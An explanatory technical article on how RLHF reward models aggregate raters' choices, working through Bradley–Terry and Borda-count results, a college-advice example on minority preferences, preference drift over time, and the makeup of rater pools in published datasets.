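# Minority views and changing preferences in RLHF reward models: how the failures arise and how to test for them

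## How a reward model turns many people's choices into one score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices so that it gives any answer to any prompt a single score. Then they train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The method suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula. For example, most people can tell which of two explanations is clearer, though few could define clarity precisely enough for a program to measure it. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised the standard form of RLHF in 2017, and by 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were all using it on their chat models.

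Critics' two main complaints are that a single score learned from a small or unusual group of people leaves out minority views, and that a score learned from old choices becomes outdated when preferences change.

### The three training steps

Training starts from a base model, which has learned to continue text by predicting the next word in a very large body of writing. If asked a question, it may well reply with more questions. Developers therefore use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on prompts paired with good answers, written by people or other models, until it reliably answers.

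The fine-tuned model then writes two or more answers to each prompt, and a rater, who may be a paid worker or a user of the product, marks the better one. The raters for one dataset are called its rater pool. Some interfaces also ask how much better the answer is. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, reports that Anthropic's early RLHF work used an eight-point scale for this, but that its developers reduced each rating to a plain choice before training. A plain choice doesn't show how strongly the rater prefers an answer. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which option A is always worth 1 to the rater, while option B is worth 10 on 40% of occasions and looks worthless on the rest. The rater picks A 60% of the time, although B is worth at least 4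 on average.

To turn choices into numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $A$ and $B$ are the two answers, and $r(x,A)$ is the score of answer $A$ to that prompt. The logistic function $\sigma$, written out on the right-hand side, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and $e$ is a constant, about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding 5 to every score leaves the probability unchanged. The formula does not include who is choosing or when. Both are examples of hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given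 to the reward model.

The reward model is itself a language model, altered so that it outputs a number instead of text. Developers adjust its parameters, written $\phi$, to make this loss as small as possible:

$$L(\phi) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \sigma\big(r_\phi(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r_\phi(x_i, y_i^{-})\big)$$

There are $n$ comparisons. In comparison number $i$, $x_i$ is the prompt, $y_i^{+}$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_i^{-}$ the one the rater rejected; $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the choices that raters really made. (Anyone checking the formula should know that Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, print an equivalent expression with the two scores swapped, which would teach the model to prefer the rejected answer.)

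Suppose a prompt asks how to get red wine out of a shirt. Answer A is three lines long and answer B fills a page. The reward model scores them 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a rater picks A is $1/(1+e^{-0.8})$, or about 0.69. If the rater picks A, the comparison adds $-\ln 0.69 = 0.37$ to the training loss. If the rater picks B, it adds $-\ln 0.31 = 1.17$, and training narrows the gap between the scores.

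Suppose 100 raters judge the same pair and 70 choose A. Each choice of A pushes the score difference up with a strength of 0.31, the probability the model gave to B. Each choice of B pushes it down with a strength of 0.69, the probability the model gave to A. The totals are 21.7 up and 20.7 down, so the difference grows slightly. If nothing else in the data interferes, it settles at 0.847, where the predicted chance of A is 0.70. The model keeps only this difference from the 100 judgments. It would be the same if every rater were torn and picked A seven times in ten, or if 70 people firmly wanted the short answer and 30 firmly wanted the long one.

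In the last step, developers train the language model, which from here on is the policy, to score well. They choose its parameters $\theta$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over prompts $x$ from a collection $D$ and over answers $y$ that the policy writes. The policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and the fine-tuned starting model gives the same answer with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The second term is a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the starting model, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Developers need the penalty because the reward model is only an approximation. Casper and colleagues report that without the penalty, language models often drift into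 nonsensical text.

The penalty also affects how often the trained policy gives the long answer, which 30 raters preferred. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often and never says anything else. At $\beta = 1$, the trained policy gives A and B in the ratio 7 to 3, which matches the raters' split. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is about 4,800 to 1, and the long answer almost disappears. Real training stops short of this optimum but moves the policy toward it.

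Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the same Bradley–Terry assumption. As Coyne notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), it uses no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. DPO scores an answer as $\beta \ln(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$, puts that score into the loss above, and trains the language model itself to predict the raters' choices.

### Three claims that can be true or false separately

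The common criticism that an RLHF reward model does not represent people combines at least three claims, about sampling, aggregation and time. Evidence for one does not support the others.

The wine-stain example can show all three. In the rater pool, 70% preferred the short answer. Suppose that only 40% do in the target population, the people whose preferences the model is supposed to serve. Because of sampling, the reward model then ranks the pair the wrong way round for most of these people. A representative pool would fix this, moving the score difference from 0.847 in favour of the short answer to 0.405 in favour of the long one. But because of aggregation, the ranking would still go against the 40% who prefer the short answer. Suppose also that two years later people have grown impatient and 55% prefer the short answer. The representative dataset is now out of date, while the unrepresentative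 one agrees with the majority, so a single comparison with current opinion is not a good way to judge a dataset.

If the sampling claim is correct, showing the same pairs of answers to a representative sample of the target population should reverse the majority choice on some pairs, and a reward model fitted to the new choices should rank those pairs differently. A mismatch in age or nationality between the raters and the target population is not enough to establish this. A pool of 25-year-olds, for example, may choose between two answers about stain removal much as older people would.

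If the aggregation claim is right, then even with a perfectly representative sample of raters, the reward model will match some groups' choices much better than others' on prompts where the groups disagree, and more comparisons from the same mix of people will not close the gap. In the example, a model fitted to the representative pool predicts the choices of every firm supporter of the long answer correctly and those of every firm supporter of the short one wrongly, for an overall accuracy of 60%. Telling the model which group a rater belongs to should improve its predictions. Without such information, the disagreement can be impossible to recover. Casper and colleagues cite a 2016 proof by Zhao and others that binary choices alone cannot identify a mixture of different reward functions. The pooled score instead roughly reflects an answer's Borda count, which is how often people prefer it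 to the alternatives on average.

To test whether preferences have changed over time, a developer can show the same two answers to comparable raters a year later. If preferences have changed, the raters should split differently, by more than the split would vary if the developer asked twice in the same week. If the split stays the same, the old data are still accurate. Showing raters a newer model's answers would not test this, since a different result could come from the answers rather than a change in preferences.

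The sampling claim also assumes that someone has defined the target population. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They might extend the designers' own judgments to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about some fact or about what a community thinks, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. On the first view, complaints about an unrepresentative pool are misplaced. OpenAI's researchers openly took this view in their 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, writing that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. A developer who takes this view can answer the sampling objection but has a weaker answer to the problem of changing preferences, because designers change their minds too. It has no answer at all if it also tells the public that the model reflects people's values in general.

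### Early statements of the criticism

In a survey published in July 2023, Casper and colleagues divided the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better methods could address within RLHF, and fundamental ones, which would require a method other than RLHF. They classed the selection of representative raters as tractable. They considered the use of one reward function for a diverse society fundamental because, they argued, current techniques treat differences between raters as noise, so "when preferences differ, the majority wins".

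The survey cited three earlier projects as evidence of disagreement. In these projects, raters agreed with each other, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. Disagreement is therefore common, but these figures do not separate settled differences between people from disagreement caused by haste, close calls or vague instructions, and only settled differences support the aggregation claim.

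Changing preferences get less attention. The survey mentions that preferences "evolve over time" while discussing why a reward function fits even one person badly, and it classes that whole problem as fundamental. The label seems too strong for change over time alone, because developers can collect the comparisons again, and the survey describes RLHF as a procedure that they repeat in practice.

Lambert and colleagues drew on the history of economics and control theory. Control engineers designed reinforcement learning for problems where the reward is stable, such as using as little energy as possible, and RLHF adopted their methods even though its reward is not stable. Lambert and colleagues listed premises that practitioners rely on without stating them, two of which correspond closely to the aggregation and time claims. The first is that one model can successfully represent many users'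 preferences by pooling them, and the second is that shifts in preference across time and context do not make the reward function unsuitable as a target. They also asked how many people it takes to represent a population and whether repetitive labelling changes a rater's own preferences. They warned that the usual check, agreement with held-out data, was unlikely to reveal conflicts between the people who supplied the data.

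Both papers argue from theory and from other people's results. Neither includes a study in which raters judged the same answers again at a later date. Lambert and colleagues base their statement that preferences "constantly drift" on philosophy and general psychology, with no measurement of choices between model answers. As of 2023, the claim that preferences change over time was a reasonable conjecture.

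### What human preference data still do in leading models

The criticism still matters because some laboratories' own documents show that they still train on people's choices. The documents also show that human comparisons are now used alongside other sources.

Google is the most explicit about using human-preference data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists it in the post-training dataset, the data used for all training after the base model. The card also lists "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback" among the safety measures; the critic is presumably another model. It also describes reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving data. The European training-data summary for Google's *Gemma 4*, an open-weight model, also lists human-preference data in post-training.

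Anthropic still pays people to compare answers. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) says that workers on data platforms help to improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. But the stated aim of post-training is behaviour that fits a written document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes itself as playing a crucial role in training. As recently as Claude 4, the vast majority of the company's alignment training was standard chat-based RLHF data, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic now adds documents about the constitution, chats that show answers to hard questions in line with it, and a wider range of training environments. Another post by Anthropic researchers reports that the benefit of training on model-written documents of this kind lasted through later reinforcement learning.

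OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card says that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate some of the training data. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) adds interactions from ChatGPT and Codex (subject to users' settings), material made by vendors and experienced professionals, and synthetic data from the company's earlier models. These sources are compatible with a reward model fitted to people's choices, but the summary does not mention comparisons between answers, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI still uses such a model.

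Some of the other training signals are open to the same criticism. With AI feedback, a language model ranks the responses in place of a human rater, and in constitutional AI it ranks them by principles that people wrote. The developer can fit a reward model to those rankings with the same loss. The sampling question then becomes who wrote the principles and whose writing shaped the judging model, and the time question becomes when the principles were last revised. Automatic checks don't require sampling a population. Lambert describes preference pairs in mathematics where the chosen answer is correct and the rejected one is wrong, and pairs in which only one answer obeys an instruction, such as starting every sentence with the letter g. Tone, length, tact and the handling of contested questions have no such check, so a score learned from people, or from a model imitating them, has the most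 room to misrepresent some people's preferences in these areas.

Laboratories also have some reason to renew their human data. Lambert explains that comparisons work best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related model, since each model family has its own writing style. Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages, and a typical smaller contract with a data vendor delivers weekly batches over about six weeks. A developer who works this way gets recent choices as a by-product, but does not have to drop the older comparisons or ask anyone to compare the old answers again.

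Developers of leading models have not made public how much human choices shape the models' final behaviour. Lambert (2026) says that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them. The *Google Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models marks Google's methods of acquiring data as "not disclosed", partly because Google introduced its list of them with "for example".

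## What a single score does to disagreement

Even if the raters match the target population exactly, the developer still has to fit one score to people who want different things. The result follows from the loss function, so it can be worked out on paper.

### One score averages the groups' choices

Take one prompt with two answers, A and B. Group $u$ supplies a share $\eta_u$ of the comparisons between them, and its members pick A with probability $p_u$. The reward model has no information about groups, so it gives the same probability $q$ of picking A for every rater. On average, each comparison adds this much to the loss:

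$$L(q) = -\sum_u \eta_u\big[p_u \ln q + (1-p_u)\ln(1-q)\big] = -\bar p \ln q - (1-\bar p)\ln(1-q), \qquad \bar p = \sum_u \eta_u p_u$$

The loss depends on the groups only through $\bar p$, the average of their choice probabilities weighted by their shares of the data. Its slope, $-\bar p/q + (1-\bar p)/(1-q)$, is zero when $q = \bar p$, so the best fit predicts the average, and the score gap between A and B is $\ln(\bar p/(1-\bar p))$. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) derives the same result for any number of groups.

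Each group of raters is weighted by its share of the comparisons rather than its size. If a fifth of the raters make half the comparisons, they get half the weight. The weights also vary from prompt to prompt if the developer assigns raters by topic.

The model averages the raters' probabilities of choosing an answer, not the strengths of their preferences. Suppose half the raters, on their own, would give A a lead of 4 points, and the other half would give B a lead of 1. The average lead for A is 1.5. But the two halves pick A with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.27, which average 0.63, so the fitted lead is only 0.51. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, a very strong preference for A raises the average only slightly more than a fairly strong one. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) generalizes this discount for scores that are linear in an answer's features and for normally distributed data. The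 fitted reward is a weighted average of the raters' own rewards, and each weight is the average slope of the logistic curve at that rater's preferences. The curve is flattest where preferences are strongest, so raters with the strongest preferences get the least weight.

A developer cannot detect the disagreement from the training loss. When $\bar p$ is 0.8, the lowest possible loss is 0.50 per comparison, whether 80% of raters always choose one response and 20% always choose the other, or every rater chooses the first response 80% of the time.

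### The college-advice example

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a company whose chatbot helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which answers they find helpful. Some answers include information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but most of the customers have high incomes and would rather read about something else.

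Suppose 80% of the raters have high incomes and always pick answer A, which leaves out the grant. The other 20% always pick answer B, which includes it. The average probability of picking A is 0.8, so the score gap is $\ln(0.8/0.2) = \ln 4$, or about 1.39, in favour of A.

If a high-income student loses 1 unit in wasted time by reading about the grant, and a low-income student who needs it to pay for college gains 10 units, the average benefit of including it is $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$. Including it is better on average whenever the low-income students gain more than four times what the others lose, but the score gap is $\ln 4$ whether they gain 2 units or 2,000.

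Even a better method of fitting the reward model could not recover the average benefit from the same choice data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two imaginary populations. In one, half the people gain 3 from answer B and half lose 1, for an average gain of 1. In the other, half gain 1 from B and half lose 3, for an average loss of 1. Both populations split 50–50 between the answers, so any method that uses only the choices must give the same result for both and be wrong about at least one.

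This proof assumes that people always pick the answer that is better for them. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) instead assumes that each person chooses with some randomness, following a personal Bradley–Terry model, so people with weaker preferences choose less consistently. If high-income students prefer A by 1 point on the score scale, they pick it only 73% of the time. With low-income students still picking B almost every time, A wins 58% of all comparisons and its lead shrinks from 1.39 to 0.34. If high-income students prefer A by less than 0.51 points, B wins. But this correction happens only because the majority's preference is weak. A greater need among low-income students would barely change the result, because they already pick B almost every time.

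Gölz and colleagues also calculate how bad the outcome can get, with benefits scaled from 0 to 1 and $k$ measuring how closely people's choices follow their benefits. If each rater makes a single comparison, then for any training method there is a population whose best achievable average benefit is at least $\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$ times what the method delivers. This factor is about 2.5 at $k = 5$. For standard RLHF, the worst-case factor is at least about twice as large when $k$ is large. Typical populations may do much better than these worst cases.

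Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled ranking agrees with the average benefit if people's departures from that average are independent from one answer to the next and follow the same reasonably ordinary distribution for every answer. Disagreement over which of two explanations is clearer may come close to meeting these conditions. The grant example does not, because the benefit of one answer varies far more between people than the benefit of the other.

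### Training can magnify the gap

As before, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. If the score gap is $\ln 4$ and the starting model gives A and B equally often, the trained policy gives them in the ratio $4^{1/\beta}$ to 1. The table also includes a nearly even split among raters.

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Minority's answer, raters split 80–20 | Minority's answer, raters split 51–49 |
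|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 5.9% | 48% |
| 0.1 | about one in a million | 40% |

Even with the 51–49 split, the minority's answer appears less than 2% of the time when the penalty is as weak as $\beta = 0.01$. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that the best policy always gives the majority's answer when there is no penalty. The paper calls the extreme form of this effect preference collapse and shows that it can happen even when the reward model represents the raters' choices perfectly. So when a policy ignores a minority, the reward model may not be at fault.

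The trained policy also depends on the starting model. At $\beta = 1$, it matches the raters' 80–20 split only because the starting model mentioned the grant half the time. If the starting model had mentioned the grant 90% of the time, the trained policy would mention it 69% of the time, and from a start of 10%, less than 3% of the time. Xiao and colleagues attribute this bias to the penalty itself, which ties the policy to a model not yet trained on human preferences.

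Even matching the raters' split would not help the low-income students much. A policy that mentions the grant in a random fifth of its answers leaves four out of five of them uninformed, and mentions it to a fifth of the students who have no use for it. The low-income students would do better with a policy that could distinguish them from the others, or with an answer somewhere between A and B.

### With three or more answers, the majority can lose

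Most prompts have many possible answers, and the reward model has to place them all on one scale. With $m$ answers, the Borda count of answer $a$ is

$$\text{Borda}(a) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss ranks answers by their Borda counts, whatever the hidden context behind the choices. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, that every pair of answers is equally likely to come up, and that the model can give each answer any score independently of the others. It also assumes that the loss has a minimum at finite scores, which a small penalty on large scores guarantees.

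A short proof by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, shows why. At the minimum, the slope of the loss with respect to each score $r_a$ is zero, which means that

$$\sum_{b\neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

The model may get individual pairs wrong, but the total of its predictions for each answer must be right. Adding $\sigma(0) = \tfrac12$ to both sides of the equation extends the left-hand sum to all $m$ answers, so it becomes $f(r_a)$, where $f(t) = \sum_b \sigma(t - r_b)$. Because $f$ is the same for every answer and rises with $t$, an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking the players in a tournament.

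To see what this means for majorities, suppose the chatbot can leave the grant out (A), mention it in one line (B) or spend a page on it (C). This time 60% of raters rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40%, who need the grant, rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (no mention) | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 0 |
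| B (one line) | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| C (full page) | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 | −1.24 |

The model ranks answer B first, although 60% of raters think A is the best of the three, so A beats each of the others head to head. The model also predicts that 58% of raters will choose B over A, but only 40% do.

Casper and colleagues' phrase "the majority wins" is therefore accurate for two answers but not in general. Gârbacea (2026) still uses the simpler version in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, arguing that if 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, training will favour directness. This is true if those are the only two options, but a direct answer with one caveat could beat both.

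The majority's favourite can lose even when it also has the highest average benefit. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, the first answer gives 60% of people a benefit of 10 and the rest nothing. The second gives 90% of people a benefit of 3 and the others 1, and the third gives everyone 2. The first answer has the highest average benefit, 6 against 2.8 and 2, and 60% of people prefer it to each alternative. The second still has the highest Borda count, because 90% of people prefer it to the third.

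This tendency to compromise is a fault only in some cases. One line about the grant is arguably the best of the three answers above, since it takes most students a few seconds to read and tells the rest what they need to know. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which compromise serves users poorly. One third of users strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and the last third slightly prefer medium length. Medium summaries narrowly have the highest Borda count but the lowest average benefit. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this could be one reason why some models' answers feel like "the safe average". That is a prediction from the theorem, and safety training could produce the same blandness.

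### What can change the ranking

The theorem's assumptions matter in practice, and the choice of which answers to compare may matter most. If raters had not seen C, the full-page answer, A would have beaten B by 60 to 40. In a more general version of the theorem, developers draw both answers in each comparison from the same distribution, and common answers get more weight in the Borda count. B then comes first in the example only if C makes up more than a fifth of the answers drawn. A language model that writes many paraphrases of C could raise C's share above a fifth without any rater changing their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe this sensitivity to near-duplicates as a known weakness of the Borda count that standard reward learning inherits.

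Shirali and colleagues construct a case with two equally large groups in which raising a third answer's share of the sample from 2% to 4% changes which answer comes first. They also used a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated a reward function for each political group. The Borda count then put "not too likely" first, while the average reward put "not at all likely" first. Moderately changing how often each option came up also changed the Borda winner. They chose this question as an illustration, and the respondents were reporting their own plans, not comparing a chatbot's answers. The example shows that real differences of opinion can be large enough to cause the problem, but not how often they do so in RLHF data.

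How developers prepare the data can also change the rule. Some collect several judgments of each pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, the reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. Under that rule, A comes first in the three-answer example. In the two-answer example, the 80–20 split becomes 100–0, so only regularisation or stopping training early limits the score gap. Anyone evaluating a reward model should therefore find out whether its developers trained it on individual judgments or majority votes.

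Real reward models also cannot set each answer's score independently, because they use the same parameters for every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that fitted scores closely followed the Borda count in a small simulation, but each answer there was a single number between 0 and 1, which is far simpler than language. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a model limited to a weighted sum of fixed features can, in some constructed cases, rank an answer below one that every rater likes less. The Borda count theorem is a good guide to the direction in which the loss pushes the scores, but it does not guarantee how any particular pair will be ranked.

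Finally, the Borda count can reward insincere choices. If the 60% in the three-answer example pretended to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would fall from 0.70 to 0.40 and A would come first. This is a greater concern when raters are users who care about the outcome than when they are paid workers with no stake in it.

### A lower bound on a minority's loss

Chakraborty and colleagues go further and derive a minimum amount that a minority group must lose. They compare the policy trained on the pooled reward with the policy that would result from training on group $u$'s own reward. They evaluate both by group $u$'s reward, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, and call the difference the alignment gap. Their theorem states that

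$$\text{gap}_u \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L}\cdot\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{D^2}$$

The terms are as follows:

- $1-\eta_u$ is the share of the comparisons that come from everyone else. It is 0.8 for a group that supplies 20% of the data and 0.99 for one that supplies 1%, so the bound hardly rises as a small group gets smaller.
- $\epsilon$ measures how unusual the group is. It is the distance between the choice probabilities of group $u$ and a reference group, minus the largest distance between the reference group and any group other than $u$. For a single pair of answers, the distance is the difference between the groups' probabilities of picking A.
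- $\beta$ is the penalty strength. A weak penalty lets the policy move further, so a mistaken reward does more harm.
- $D$ is the maximum length of the list of numerical features that describes an answer, treated as a vector. The proof assumes that every reward is a weighted sum of these features.
- $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the features. It is zero if some features are redundant, and the bound is then zero as well.
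- $L$ is 1 divided by the smallest probability that a policy gives to any answer.

The proof begins with the averaging result. Suppose the low-income 20% pick the grant answer 90% of the time and the high-income 80% pick it 10% of the time. The pooled probability is $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26$, which is 0.64 below the minority's 0.9. With only two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between their probabilities, here 0.8, so $\epsilon(1-\eta_u) = 0.8 \times (1-0.2)$ is also 0.64. The proof then shows that a difference this large in the probabilities requires a difference of at least $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)/4D$ in the reward parameters. The last step converts that difference into a loss for the group.

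That last step depends on the square of the parameter difference, but the printed formula squares only $D$. The numerator should be $\epsilon^2(1-\eta_u)^2$, which is smaller. The bound still rises with a group's distinctiveness and falls as the group's share of the data grows, but the size of the printed bound is not reliable.

The bound would be of little practical use even with the correction. A language model gives almost every long text a tiny probability, so $L$ is very large and the guaranteed loss is close to zero. The bound can also miss minorities altogether, because if two small groups are equally far from the majority and no further from each other, $\epsilon$ is zero or less for both.

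A more basic problem is that the alignment gap does not isolate the reward model. For any policy $\pi$, the gap equals $\beta$ times the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_u)$ over the answers that $\pi$ gives, where $\pi_u$ is the group's own best policy. This is zero only if the two policies are identical. Two groups with different best policies therefore cannot both have a gap of zero under any shared policy, whether or not the developer used a reward model to train it.

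The example shows how much of the loss comes from sharing a policy. The table assumes $\beta = 1$ and an even start.

| Shared policy | Answers with grant information | Gap for low-income 20% | Gap for high-income 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the pooled reward | 26% | 1.16 | 0.10 |
| Trained on the average of the groups' true rewards | 21% | 1.32 | 0.05 |
| Even split | 50% | 0.51 | 0.51 |

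If the developer knew both groups' rewards perfectly and maximised the average, the minority would be slightly worse off than with the pooled reward model. The average gap across all students would fall only from 0.315 to 0.308. Max-min training, which aims to help the worst-off group, would produce the even split here, which is better for the minority. That improvement comes from a different view of fairness, not a more accurate reward model.

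The reward model is more clearly at fault when one group has much more at stake. With the earlier benefits of 10 and −1, a policy trained on the true average would include the grant 77% of the time. A policy trained on the pooled choices would include it 20% of the time if students always picked the answer better for them. The theorem does not cover the useful comparison, which is between the developer's policy and the best shared policy for the developer's stated goal. Chakraborty and colleagues also measured reward models' accuracy on simulated groups, which is more direct evidence of what a minority loses.

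### When the prompt shows what the user needs

All of these calculations hold the prompt fixed, but a reward model's score for an answer also depends on the prompt. Suppose a student writes, "My family earns $28,000 a year. How can I pay for college?" A high-income rater would probably also choose the answer with the grant, which would remove the disagreement. A single reward model can score the grant highly for this student and lower for someone who asks how to polish an essay for Yale. Defenders of a single score can fairly say that many apparent conflicts between groups are differences between situations.

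Siththaranjan and colleagues found evidence for this while preparing an experiment. They used a public Anthropic dataset in which raters had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They expected the two standards to conflict in a single reward model, but models trained on the combined data could identify from the prompt which standard applied, because most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour and most of the helpfulness prompts were ordinary requests.

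GPT-3.5 relabelled a random half of the data by the opposite standard, which created a conflict because the prompt no longer showed which standard applied. Reward models were then tested on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 3.7% of cases, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on both kinds of label. The experiment involved two labelling standards, not two groups of people, and the paper gives no figures for the original data. The results do suggest that a single score can serve different purposes when the prompt distinguishes them, but does much worse when the prompt does not.

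Prompts often don't mention family income, since a student who has never heard of the Pell Grant has no particular reason to bring it up. If only some students mention it, the result can be worse for low-income students who don't. Suppose 20 of every 100 students are low-income, 6 of those 20 mention their family income, and the reward model learns to treat their prompts separately. The remaining prompts come from 80 high-income and 14 low-income students, and the score gap against the grant on those prompts rises from 1.39 to 1.74. At $\beta = 0.5$, a policy that started out equally likely to mention the grant or not would mention it to those 14 students 3% of the time, down from 5.9%.

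The reply also depends on raters choosing on behalf of the person in the prompt. If high-income raters see that a student is poor but still pick the answer they find more interesting themselves, the gap stays at $\ln 4$. Some disagreements remain even when all the raters know the user's situation and try to help. For example, two raters may both want the best for a low-income student but disagree about whether an adviser should recommend a large loan.

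Developers can add context that the user did not type, such as stated preferences or a summary of earlier chats. Gârbacea notes that this requires no change to the model's parameters, but that long histories have to be shortened, which loses information, and that prompts change a model's surface behaviour more easily than its underlying reasoning. A reward model is also unlikely to learn how this kind of context should affect its scores unless its training comparisons include it. A developer can check a particular case by adding a sentence about family income to the prompt and rescoring the same two answers. If the answer without the grant still scores higher, the reward model is not using the income information.

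## Comparing the raters with the people the model serves

The sampling claim is the easiest of the three to start checking, because a developer should already have the records needed for the first check. That check is to name the target population, describe the rater pool and compare the two.

### Naming the target population

Whether a pool of raters is representative depends on whom the model is meant to serve. In the college-advice example, most of the company's customers had high incomes. A pool with 80% high-income raters could match those customers well but still be a poor match for college applicants as a whole. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, lists several groups with a stake in a model: the organisation training it, the customers building products on it, the people using those products,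 and the wider population the products affect.

A developer who compares raters with the model's users must still decide whether to count people or messages. If a tenth of users send half the messages, a rater pool matched to the messages gives each heavy user nine times the weight of a lighter user.

The developer should record the number of raters, the share of comparisons each one supplied, their countries, languages, ages and politics, and the instructions they followed. It should also record how the raters were chosen, since a hiring test can shape a pool as much as nationality does.

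### What developers have documented

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Only 19 answered a voluntary survey about their backgrounds, in which 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The contractors weren't typical Americans, then, or even typical of their own countries, because OpenAI selected them partly for how often they agreed with its own researchers when ranking answers and flagging sensitive text, with a soft cutoff of 75%. This favours people who judge as the researchers do, a bias that data on age and nationality wouldn't reveal.

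Ouyang and colleagues tested whether other people shared the contractors' preferences. A separate group from the same vendors, who had not taken the screening test, preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the contractors did. The researchers also split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by those in the group left out. The drop is small, but everyone came through the same two companies, so the result is weak evidence about anyone else's preferences.

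*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the people who produced Anthropic's public dataset. Most of the data came from US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Anthropic noticed that roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data, judged them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and drew up a list of "select" workers to keep using. None of the 28 select workers in its survey was over 54. Of the 115 general workers, one was Hispanic, compared with about one in five people in the US. *LaMDA* (2022) acknowledges a similar problem at Google, where the crowdworkers might not reflect the user base and too many were aged 25 to 34.

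Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited more widely for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023 they paid 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to fill in a survey, talk to language models and rate the answers on a sliding scale. They matched the UK and US samples to census figures on age, ethnicity and gender only, and those samples were still somewhat skewed. Everyone spoke English, and the full sample still leaned white, Western and educated.

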